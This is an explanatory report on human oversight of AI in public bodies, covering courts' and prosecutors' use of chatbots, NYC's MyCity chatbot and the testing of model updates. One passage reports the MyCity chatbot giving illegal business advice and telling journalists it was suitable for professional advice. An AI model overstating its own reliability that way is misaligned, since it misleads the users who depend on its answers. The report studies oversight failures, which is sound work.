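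Override records become useful when someone later checks whether the overrides were right. The office should also avoid demanding a written reason only from those who disagree. Allegheny County requires a justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which may prevent careless ones but also makes it easier to agree. Asking reviewers to support every decision, including approvals, with one specific fact from the file would treat both choices alike.

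A second signature helps less than it seems to. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a case from Brazil's Federal District in which the responsible official reviewed each AI-assisted document and the head of the unit then validated it. If two reviewers each caught 20% of errors independently, together they would catch 36%, and in the earlier example about 19 errors would get through instead of 24. A unit head who assumes her colleague has read the file will catch fewer additional errors than that.

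Random sampling after approval shows how many errors the whole process missed. State and federal teams already audit a random selection of unemployment decisions every quarter, as Magesh and colleagues describe. The sample has to be large enough. If 20 wrong decisions remain among 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 of them has about a 12% chance of finding none. The sample also has to include cases that no reviewer saw. Some offices send people only the outputs that the software marks as uncertain, so an error that the software made confidently would never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight then depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

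Sampling measures errors but stops very few of them. The Home Office's 0.3% sample might be enough to estimate a failure rate, since precision depends much more on the number of summaries checked than on the percentage. Applicants whose summaries nobody checked benefit only if a bad result leads the department to fix the tool, suspend it or reopen past cases, so the department should decide beforehand what failure rate would trigger each of these.

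### Agents that take many steps

These remedies assume that the model produces something and a person then approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three common arrangements: a person approves each decision, watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, or sets goals and reviews overall results. It notes that all three were designed for classifiers, which give a person a single output.

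An agent in the benefits office might read an application, search a wage database, compare addresses, ask the applicant for a document, draft a refusal and schedule a payment to end. Suppose it takes 20 steps per case and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 180 of every 1,000 cases will contain at least one wrong step (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%).

Approving every step would require 20,000 approvals from a supervisor. At 30 seconds each, that is about 167 hours of work, most of it spent approving harmless searches. But if she approves only the final refusal, she may miss an early error. The agent might have found the wages of another person with the same name, and if every later step followed sensibly from that record, she would see a coherent refusal with a genuine wage record attached.

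A practical compromise is to require approval before any step that is hard to undo, such as sending a letter or stopping a payment, and to let the agent search freely while the software logs what it does. The approval screen should show the few facts the decision depends on, with their sources, much as the Los Angeles assistant does. Seeing an applicant's date of birth beside the wage record would let the reviewer spot the mistaken identity in seconds. The weakness is that someone has to work out in advance which steps and facts matter, but an agent is most useful for work that its designers couldn't fully specify.

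The way public bodies approve technology is also poorly suited to agents. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. Separate units, such as those for data protection and security, typically reviewed a project when it started, used new data or entered a new stage, but oversight generally wasn't continuous after approval. An agent can take a new kind of action at any time without triggering such a review, and sending every unusual action to a separate unit would overwhelm both sides.

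Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use agents to do most of the daily oversight, with some central control. Their sample of six officials, recruited through a course on AI, is small and probably unusual, but the proposal makes sense because a benefits caseworker is more likely than a security specialist to notice that an agent has misunderstood a tenancy. The officials reported that staff outside digital units already had heavy workloads and often lacked the skills for oversight. If an office gives caseworkers an agent to save time, they would have to use some of that time to monitor it.

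## Courts and prosecutors that turned to chatbots

Human sign-off should work better in the legal system than almost anywhere else, because the person who signs is usually an experienced lawyer, the decision comes with written reasons, and the losing side has a motive to look for mistakes in them. Courts and prosecution services in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and the United States have now tested that expectation by using chatbots.

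### From Prometea to ChatGPT in Buenos Aires

The public prosecution service of the City of Buenos Aires made the most direct known switch from a specialized legal tool to a chatbot. In 2017 a team led by Juan Corvalán, a deputy attorney general, built a drafting tool called Prometea. His office handles disputes with the city over matters such as housing, public-sector pay and unpaid fines. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the team trained Prometea on about 300,000 of the office's own documents, including some 2,000 rulings. A prosecutor enters a case, sometimes by number alone, and Prometea finds earlier cases with similar facts and predicts the outcome from how they ended. The prosecutor then answers a few questions, and Prometea uses the answers to assemble a draft.

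These drafts are legal opinions, though press reports often call them rulings. The prosecutor recommends an outcome to the court, and the judges still decide. A mistake in a draft therefore has to get past both a prosecutor and a court before anyone loses a home or a salary because of it.

The office credits Prometea with raising its output from about 130 cases a month to 490. But *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino* (Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño, 2026) reports that prosecutors used Prometea in 658 cases between 2017 and 2020, which an office finishing 490 cases a month would get through in about six weeks. Either Prometea handled a small share of the work or 490 was the office's output in a good month. In both cases, the tool doesn't explain why output would nearly quadruple over three years. Its accuracy is also uncertain. Böhmer and colleagues give 90%, while Apolitical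 gives 96%, a figure from the office's own early tests of how often Prometea agreed with a human expert.

Prometea's main weakness was that every new type of case required more training and adjustment. A general-purpose model doesn't have that problem, and in May 2024 the office began using ChatGPT for salary claims by public employees. According to Mendizabal's *Courts in Buenos Aires are using ChatGPT to draft rulings*, staff upload the case documents, and ChatGPT suggests a template from a catalogue and writes a draft. The office's own studies found that drafting time fell from an hour to about ten minutes. By then it had used ChatGPT for only 20 documents, so the total saving was less than 17 hours. The office was probably more attracted by not having to train a new system for each new type of claim.

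The office was replacing Prometea gradually but still used it for sensitive cases involving gender and domestic violence, according to Cohen (2024) in *ChatGPT enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push*. Confidentiality may be the reason, since using ChatGPT means sending case documents to an outside company.

The office lost some transparency when it switched from Prometea to ChatGPT. Prometea based its predictions on similar past cases, so a prosecutor could in principle read those cases and judge whether they were similar. ChatGPT's draft also reflects what the model learned in training, which nobody in the office can look up. The catalogue of templates limits this problem, because a reviewer can quickly see whether a salary claim got the right template, and any passage that departs from it should stand out.

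Even with Prometea, the office had little audit trail. Prosecutors have to review Prometea's drafts but don't have to declare that they used it, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Argentina*, part of an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice. A litigant reading an opinion couldn't tell whether a person or Prometea wrote the first draft.

Review remained compulsory, but the work before it changed. "We have become editors," Corvalán told Mendizabal. With Prometea, the prosecutor had to answer questions about the case before getting a draft, so somebody had to know the answers. In the ChatGPT procedure that Mendizabal describes, staff upload the file and ChatGPT produces the draft. If nothing has replaced those questions, the office has lost a small check that it may never have recognized as one, much as Michigan did when it automated the work of its reluctant fraud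 examiners.

Nearly all the evidence on this change comes from the office that made it. Corvalán built Prometea, runs the office that is replacing it, and co-directed *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for using chatbots in the courts. He knows the subject as well as anyone, but someone outside the office should test both tools on the same cases before another office makes the same change.

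A chatbot can have a better audit trail than Prometea had. The prosecution service of the surrounding Province of Buenos Aires, a separate institution, is piloting its own platform, ChatIA. Staff log in, see only the functions their role allows, and leave a record the service can audit. According to a second case study from Apolitical, the platform prioritizes models running on local machines, which keeps case files inside the institution.

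### Brazil's Supreme Court adds a drafting tool

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court began with a document-sorting tool called Victor, which it started building with the University of Brasília in late 2017. The court hears most appeals only if they raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the parties, and it wanted Victor to help identify those appeals. Victor turns scanned pages into text, separates and labels the documents in a file, and matches the appeal to a list of recurring constitutional themes. Its output is a label, so a clerk can check it by reading the appeal.

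Victor was not very transparent to outsiders. For *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Coelho (2025) sent the court a questionnaire and found large gains in speed. Coelho also found that the court does not publish the matches Victor makes, so a litigant whose appeal got the wrong label might never find out.

In December 2024 the court launched MARIA, a generative tool that writes text. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported three initial uses, including summaries of appeals and draft headnotes, the short summaries at the top of a judgment that lawyers use to find and cite it. According to Itabira Online, MARIA could also suggest responses to the opening petition in constitutional complaints, one type of case. The court added this general-purpose system alongside Victor, its specialized one, and MARIA took over work that people had done rather than Victor's.

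The court gave MARIA a good audit trail from the start. MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024) reports that the court's case management system records each use of MARIA and stores every text it generates. Anyone with access can compare MARIA's draft with the published version. American police departments using Draft One could not make this comparison.

Burgos (2026), in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, had MARIA write headnotes for 17 constitutional cases from the months before its launch, then scored its unedited drafts and the human-written headnotes on ten criteria. MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the judgments as the human-written ones, and some were better than the published versions. Only one of the 17 contained something invented. Their weaknesses were mostly in clarity and style, though MARIA also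 sometimes added a legal thesis of its own.

These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. With one invention in 17 drafts, the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as 29%. Burgos also found different headnotes for two cases with identical votes, and he lists varying output among his main findings. In a benefits office, such variation could determine whether someone gets paid. A different headnote doesn't change the judgment, but a lawyer searching for precedents might find one case and miss the other.

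### What changed between Brazil's two resolutions

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the administration of most Brazilian courts. It adopted its first AI rules, *Resolução nº 332* (2020), when courts used AI mainly to sort and search. A petitioner later challenged the possible use of ChatGPT to write judicial acts, in *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000*. The council rejected the petition, noting that it had already set up a working group on the subject. This eventually led to *Resolution No. 615/2025*, which replaced the earlier rules and has a chapter on language models.

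| Subject | 2020 resolution | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Courts deposit each model in Sinapses, the council's platform. People must be able to audit the explanation for any decision a model proposes. | High-risk systems need regular audits, without unrestricted access to source code. Courts that can't deposit protected components must name the models, versions and providers. |
| Logs | Courts keep a copy of the training data for each model version. No rule requires a log of each use. | The court's internal system must automatically register any use of generative AI to help draft a judicial act. |
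| Supervision | The judge must be able to supervise, and nobody is bound by the model's proposal. | The judge must also interpret, verify and review the output, and remains fully responsible. |
| Disclosure | Courts must tell outside users when a service they receive involves AI. | Courts must still inform users, but the judge chooses whether a decision mentions AI. |
| Private subscriptions | No rule. | Judges and staff may buy their own if the court offers no tool tailored to the judiciary, subject to conditions. |

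The council relaxed its demand for explanations. In 2020 its main criterion for choosing a technique to help draft decisions was that the technique explain "the steps that led to the result." A rule-based system or a decision tree could meet that standard, but a language model can only write an account of its steps, and that account may not be true. In its 2025 resolution, the council asks for explanations whenever they are technically possible. The official Portuguese text, CNJ's *Resolução nº 615* (2025), also applies this qualification to its definition of auditability, but the English translation omits the qualification there. The council could hardly have allowed chatbots under the old criterion, so in effect it gave up some transparency and asked for better records in return.

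Electronic case systems that use AI must display a list of the models and versions in use, and courts must update it at least once a year or when a model changes significantly. This list should reveal a switch from one language model to another, which few of the public registers described earlier would do.

Private subscriptions are harder to fit into that scheme. A court's system can register a draft made with the court's own tool, but it has no obvious way to detect text that a judge pastes in from a personal account. The National Council of Justice requires judges who buy their own tools, or whose staff use them, to report this periodically to the local oversight office. It also requires training, bars confidential documents unless they are anonymised or otherwise protected, and prohibits private tools for high-risk purposes. These conditions are sensible, but they depend on subscribers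 reporting honestly. A better remedy is to make private accounts unnecessary by offering courts a shared tool, such as APOIA, the assistant available on the Brazilian judiciary's national platform.

Systems that courts buy must include options to delete prompt history or not store it. This protects confidential information, but an auditor could then find a log entry showing that a judge used AI, with no record of what she asked it. The resolution would be stronger if it required courts to keep the prompts used for any signed decision and restrict access to them.

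The line between high and low risk is also unclear. Deciding how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk, while producing "supporting texts" for a judicial act is low-risk if the judge supervises and finishes the document. A chatbot that drafts a judgment does both. Whether a judge with a private subscription has broken the rules may therefore depend on how carefully she edited the draft, which nobody measures.

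The most questionable part of the resolution is that it doesn't require judges to tell the parties when they use AI. The parties are the people most likely to check a decision's citations, and an internal log does not alert them. A judge may have fair reasons to stay silent, since a losing party might appeal merely because a chatbot corrected the grammar. The council could have addressed this by requiring disclosure only when AI contributed to the reasoning or the legal research.

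The 2025 resolution refers to the judiciary in general, but it does not bind the Supreme Federal Court, which lies outside the CNJ's regulatory authority (Tamer, 2025, *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*). The CNJ had acknowledged the same limit in the preamble to the 2020 rules. The court therefore keeps MARIA's logs under its own policy, which it could change without breaking the resolution. In practice, it seems to have kept better records than an ordinary judge with a private subscription would.

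Compliance elsewhere is uneven. In May 2026, over a year after the resolution, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, was still drafting its own rules on external AI tools, according to the court's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026). The Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026) counts 178 AI initiatives in the country's courts and calls monitoring compliance a continuing challenge.

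### Judges and clerks who used chatbots on their own

Some judges were using chatbots before most courts had rules about them. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, decided an appeal about whether a health insurer could charge an autistic boy's family fees for his treatment. He asked ChatGPT several legal questions, including whether autistic children are exempt from fees for therapy, and printed the answers in his ruling. The answer to that question was yes, with a reference to Colombian regulations but not to any specific one.

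Padilla fully disclosed his use of ChatGPT, but readers had no source they could look up to check its answers. His disclosure still let others test them. Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian law and policy scholar, put the same questions to ChatGPT and got different answers, *The Guardian* reported.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of August 2024. It found no violation of due process, because Padilla had reached his decision and his reasons before he used ChatGPT. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, that judges must be open about using it and verify its output, and that the judiciary's governing council should issue guidelines. The council issued them that December.

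Research on automation bias recommends the same order of events that mattered so much to the Constitutional Court, in which the person decides first and consults the machine afterwards. This order is difficult to prove. Padilla's ruling and his own account supported it, but a less candid judge could claim the same thing about a decision that a chatbot had made for him. A log showing when the judge wrote his first draft and when he entered each prompt would be much better evidence.

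A criminal case in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, shows what can happen without such a log. In 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri convicted a man in a ruling that still contained a chatbot's message to its user, saying that point IV was re-edited, without citations and "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges noticed the message while reviewing the conviction, which they annulled on their own initiative. They ordered a new trial before a different judge.

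Richeri's final read-through plainly failed, but it's less clear what else did. The word "re-edited" could mean that the judge wrote the reasoning himself and asked a chatbot to tidy it, or that the chatbot wrote all of it. Under Brazil's resolution, the first use would be low-risk, because the substance stays the same, and the second possibly high-risk. The appeal judges didn't have the prompts, so they could not confirm that the reasoning was the judge's own. A stored conversation might have made a second trial unnecessary, or given the court a much stronger reason to order one.

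A serious objection to annulling the conviction is that law clerks routinely draft decisions that judges then sign, and courts don't treat this as handing the case to someone else. If a judge's signature makes a clerk's reasoning the judge's own, it's not obvious why it can't do the same for a chatbot's reasoning. The comparison is fair on responsibility but weaker on review. A judge can ask a clerk why a draft leaves out a witness, and can learn over months which clerks are careful. A chatbot will also answer the question, but the research on explanations shows that its answer may have little to do with how it produced the draft.

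In the United States, two judges signed AI-assisted work that they believed had come from their own staff. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in June 2025 allowing a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to proceed. The opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke the rules of both the chambers and the law school. The opinion was also published before the chambers finished its usual review.

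A lawyer for CorMedix pointed out the errors in a letter to the judge, who withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, lawyers in a separate securities case had cited it as support. Other courts may rely on a judge's mistake as law, a danger that a benefits office doesn't face in the same form.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a similarly flawed order that July, temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. A clerk had used the chatbot Perplexity to help draft it from information in the court file, and Wingate's chambers published an early draft without the normal citation checks. The state's lawyers noticed the errors, and Wingate replaced the order within days.

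Wingate at first attributed the mistakes to clerical error and refused to put the original order back on the public docket. The role of AI in both cases became public only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded an explanation. Neals told Grassley that his chambers had told staff about its ban on AI only by word of mouth, and had since put it in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

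A judge in Brazil had the same experience as Neals. According to the Oxford survey, he signed a draft without knowing that his clerk had written it with ChatGPT, and the judgment cited case law that did not exist. A regional inspectorate found no disciplinary offence and shelved the complaint, but the national council decided to investigate anyway.

In all three cases the judge was checking what looked like a junior lawyer's research. Checking only the difficult points is a reasonable way to review the work of a trusted clerk, who may misread a precedent but will rarely make one up. It works badly for chatbot output, so a judge needs to know whether the research came from a clerk or a chatbot. Disclosure inside chambers is therefore useful even where a court decides the public doesn't need to know.

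### How many judges use AI, and why

The best available figures on American federal judges' use of AI come from a survey that Northwestern University researchers published in 2026. They invited a random sample of 502 judges, and 112 (22%) responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, which can involve either an AI feature in a legal database or a general chatbot.

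With 112 responses, sampling error alone gives the 60% figure a range of roughly 51% to 69%. The 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger source of uncertainty. If none of them had used AI, the share among all the judges surveyed would be only about 13%. That is unlikely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to respond. The survey is good evidence that AI use among judges is no longer rare, but much weaker evidence that most judges have used it.

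The judges who publicly support these tools mostly describe modest uses. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, has used AI to build timelines and to suggest questions for lawyers before a hearing. An English appeal judge, Colin Birss, called ChatGPT "jolly useful" after it wrote a paragraph for one of his judgments. He had asked it to summarise an area of law he already knew, so he could tell at once whether the paragraph was right. Similarly, the Argentine province of Río Negro has a protocol that allows staff to use generative AI only for tasks where they know enough to verify the result.

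Kevin Newsom, who sits on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has made the most careful argument for judges using chatbots. In a 2024 insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", he suggested that chatbots could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday language. Judges already consult dictionaries for this, and they can pick the dictionary that suits them. In a later case, he asked three chatbots ten times each whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" him. The wording of the answers varied, but their core was the same.

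Newsom's method is a good example of how to use an unpredictable tool. He published his questions, repeated them, and reported the results in separate opinions that did not decide either case. But this took far more effort than a busy judge would put into a routine order. Thirty chatbot answers could also all be wrong about ordinary meaning in the same way, since the models learn from much of the same text.

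Most judges are probably interested in chatbots because of their backlogs. Coelho cites 82.7 million pending cases in Brazil in March 2024, and people whose cases wait for years are also badly served by the courts. Specialized systems can reduce delays too. Río Negro built one that checks debt certificates and prepares files in tax collection cases. The Oxford survey reports that it cut the average time from about 6.5 working days to 2.9, with judges still responsible for the legal reasoning. When cases are that uniform, a narrow tool can save time while keeping the fixed inputs that make it easy to check.

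The American courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, about a week after Neals withdrew his opinion. It allows judges and staff to use AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users are accountable for everything the tools produce and should verify all of it. They should also consider whether to disclose that they used AI. The guidance encourages each court to write its own policy.

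Verification is the right thing to ask for, but the guidance leaves each chambers to work out how to do it. Neals already had a ban and Wingate had several levels of review, but both safeguards failed because someone published a draft too early. Ivana Feldfeber, who runs the Argentine organisation DataGénero, similarly told the Oxford researchers that her country's protocols are too vague without operating procedures. For instance, a guideline might tell staff to anonymise a document without explaining how to do it safely. Brazil's automatic register of AI use is more demanding than anything in the American guidance, but it would probably have missed an intern using ChatGPT without permission.

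### Mistakes that nobody catches

We know about these cases because somebody caught them or the judge volunteered the information. If the Northwestern answers are typical, several hundred federal judges use AI every week, yet only two withdrawn orders had become a public scandal by late 2025. The other judges may check their drafts well, or they may make mistakes that are harder to see. We can't tell which from the published cases, because a successful check and an unnoticed error both leave an ordinary-looking order.

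The mistakes people discovered were unusually easy to recognise. A reader can see on the page, or easily look up, that a quotation appears in no judgment, that a party isn't in the lawsuit, or that a chatbot's note to its user was left in. Omissions are harder to spot. The losing lawyer might notice that the court hadn't answered her best argument, but human judges leave arguments unanswered too, so she would have no particular reason to suspect a chatbot.

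Detection also depended on well-funded opponents. CorMedix had a large law firm and Mississippi had its attorney general's office, and each had a strong interest in finding fault with the order. Many people in court have no lawyer. The defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never responded, so if a clerk there relied on an invented precedent, probably nobody would read the judgment closely enough to find it.

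Brazil's inspectors found one case through statistics instead, opening an investigation into a judge whose monthly output had reportedly jumped from about 80 decisions to 969. That is one decision every 11 minutes over 22 eight-hour working days. The inspectors found decisions that lacked proper reasons, left evidence unanalysed and cited precedents that didn't exist. Counting decisions takes a court almost no effort and doesn't depend on a litigant's resources, but it would miss a judge who used a chatbot just as carelessly while still issuing the usual 80 decisions a month.

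Courts could catch invented precedents without waiting for a complaint. Before a clerk publishes an order, software can look up every case it cites and compare each quotation with the original. This check would probably have stopped the CorMedix opinion, regardless of who wrote it or what tools they admitted using. To find omissions, a court would still have to check a random sample of signed decisions against the full case files.

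## Testing a replacement and each new model version

Most of the known mistakes in those court cases were discovered only after a judge had signed the decision. An office that replaces a scoring tool can look for the new system's mistakes beforehand by running it on past cases and comparing its answers with the correct ones.

The office may have seen such a test done for the tool it is replacing. Suppose the scoring tool's developers ran their formula on several thousand old applications and found serious errors in 40% of those that scored above 15, but in only 5% of the rest. This validation study tested one formula with twelve inputs. A chatbot reads the whole application, so its verdict may depend on things the developers never varied, such as spelling or the order of the documents. It also writes a paragraph instead of giving a score, so there is no equivalent of the 15-point threshold.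 It may need several runs per application, while the formula needed only one. The office can reuse the old applications if someone kept them, but it has to measure the chatbot's error rate from scratch.

### What New York tested before launching MyCity

New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners is an unusually well-documented case of a public body launching a general-purpose model with little evidence of testing, though it did not replace a scoring tool. The city launched it in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 official web pages. Two years later, the city's technology office gave auditors a one-page summary of its 2023 test, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. Outsiders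 can't tell whether the office tested more than it wrote down.

When journalists ran their own tests in March 2024, the chatbot told them that businesses could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). All of this is illegal, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to state the minimum wage correctly. A city lawyer could probably have written correct answers to these ordinary questions in an afternoon. That same month, the city's commissioner for small businesses had told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust".

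The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser compared them to the early errors of MapQuest, the online map service. The comparison has some merit, since real users ask questions that no tester would think of. But it holds only if the city measures whether the answers are improving, and the city's measurements were poor.

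In its reply to the audit, the technology office claimed that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the office had not divided by the number of questions people asked. When the auditors did so, the figures for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office and the auditors also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors therefore reported 71% negative feedback, while the office preferred about 2.25%, roughly the 50 negative ratings divided by all the questions. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people who rate answers aren't typical users and may be satisfied with a wrong answer, such as one telling an employer that he can keep his workers' tips.

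The auditors' own tests are more informative. When they asked the chatbot about business waste, it said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when they put the words in a more usual order. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The New York City Comptroller warned that people with learning disabilities or limited English might therefore get worse service. A test that used only well-written questions would have missed this risk.

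In January 2026, almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the journalists' reporting and told him about it. The city's own monitoring apparently played no part in the decision.

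### What general benchmarks leave out

The city would not have found the problem from a provider's benchmark scores either. A model can do very well on a law exam and still give a wrong answer about New York's requirement, in force since 2020, that most shops accept cash. A benchmark also tests the model alone, while the public uses it with the city's instructions and documents.

Agent benchmarks test tasks that take several steps, so they might seem closer to office work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses public administration research to set out what such a benchmark would need in the public sector. It should test a whole process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, using realistic tasks and data. The tasks should be ones that public bodies do, or ones subject to the same requirements. The benchmark should also report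 how often the system succeeds, what it costs to run, and whether it treats different groups fairly.

They then used a language model to sort more than 1,300 papers by these criteria, and no benchmark met them all. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and these covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security. Cost figures appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness figures in 1.9%. One paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither.

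The counts are approximate. The researchers labelled 54 papers themselves to check the model's sorting, and its labels matched theirs poorly on which benchmarks were process-based. The model applied that label more often than they did, so there may be fewer than eight. But it classified fewer papers as public-sector work, so it may also have missed some. These errors are unlikely to change the main finding, because papers so rarely report fairness at all.

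Better public-sector benchmarks would help an office decide which models to test. The food stamp benchmark from Vals AI is much closer to the benefits office's work than a law exam is, but it can't include the office's own prompt, its manual or the kind of scanned forms its applicants send in.

### Running a side-by-side trial

In a side-by-side trial, the office runs the old and new systems on the same cases. It might draw 1,000 applications at random from the past year. Staff shouldn't choose the cases, because they tend to remember unusual ones. If a group such as self-employed applicants is small, the office can draw extra cases from it and report those results separately. The chatbot should get each application as it arrived, including spelling mistakes. Whoever writes the prompt must not see these cases, or they may adjust it until it works on them, and the trial would then overstate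 how well the chatbot handles other applications.

Next, the office settles on the correct answers before anyone sees what either system produced. Two experienced caseworkers can independently decide whether each file needed closer review, and a third can settle disagreements. Using the office's past decisions as the answer key would take much less work, but it would mark a chatbot correct for repeating old mistakes. It would also leave gaps, because staff closely examined only the applications that scored above 15 and don't know how many errors the others contained.

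Both systems then judge every case, with the chatbot set up exactly as it would be in daily use. Repeating each case a few times shows how much of the difference between the systems is chance, but the office should decide in advance which run counts. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring tool right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Scoring tool wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
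| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. To find out whether that could be luck, the office can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 80 cases that exactly one system got right:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0

If the two systems were equally accurate, those 80 cases should split roughly evenly, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A result of 5.0 is therefore decent evidence that the chatbot is more accurate on cases like these, though the true improvement could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Using the same cases for both systems matters because the office couldn't have ruled out chance if it had tested each system on a different 1,000 applications and got the same 90% and 92%.

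Although the chatbot is two points more accurate overall, it gets 30 cases wrong that the old scoring tool got right. Some of these applicants will wait weeks for a needless review, and others will get the wrong payment because nobody looked at a mistake in their file. That isn't enough reason to reject the chatbot, since the scoring tool gets 50 other cases wrong that the chatbot gets right, and those applicants have just as good a claim to a correct decision. But the errors may not be equally serious. If most of the 50 corrected errors had delayed applicants by a few days, and most of the 30 new ones cost them a month's rent, the office would do better to keep the scoring tool despite its lower accuracy.

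Someone should therefore read all 30 files. Suppose 18 of them belong to self-employed people, who account for only 50 of the 1,000 applications. The chatbot has then made new errors on 36% of that group's applications, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show. The office could rewrite the prompt, but it would have to test the new version on fresh cases, because the prompt's author now knows what went wrong in the old ones.

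Some failures are serious enough that the office wants none at all, such as a chatbot that invents a document. If it sees none in 300 cases, it may feel safe, but a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three gives a less comforting answer. When a failure never occurs in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 cases, that is 1%. (With a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

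In an office with 100,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate would affect 1,000 people. The office would need about 3,000 test cases without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. The limit is much higher for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 cases included translated documents, the failure rate for such cases could still be as high as about 10%.

### How behaviour changes between versions

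A trial tests one version of a model, and the provider may replace that version within months. Google released four versions of its Gemini Flash model, 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026. Recent experiments suggest that a newer version can do worse than the one it replaces when given the same prompt.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) used the same prompts to test how successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama graded a passage's relevance to a search query, from 0 to 3. Newer versions did not consistently match human grades more closely. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56% of the time on one set of queries, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it 36% of the time. With a more structured prompt, the same update raised the figure from 39% to 45%. An office therefore can't rely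 on another organisation's experience of an update unless the two use very similar prompts.

A new version can be more accurate overall and still get wrong some of what its predecessor got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but 5.7% of all judgments changed from right to wrong. The figure was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct judgments, but they must be shares of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgments would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

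Grading search results is more subjective than checking a benefits file, and a "wrong" grade may be off by only one point, but the larger changes are still hard to dismiss. Repeated runs of the Gemini models gave almost identical overall accuracy, so random variation probably explains little of the change in the averages.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found such flips in updates to small open-weight models, even though every newer model was more accurate on average. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, and each newer version failed between 17 and 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The new errors could be basic. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated a teacher's weekly income as $7,425,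 but Qwen 3 answered $2,925.

Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that software might use to flag these cases for a caseworker as they come in, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. None worked best everywhere. On a large multiple-choice test, among questions the old model had answered correctly, ranking by low confidence placed a flipped question above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an office handling a new application doesn't know whether the old model would have been right, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. For now, rerunning a set of cases with known answers is a much more reliable way to find out what an update has broken.

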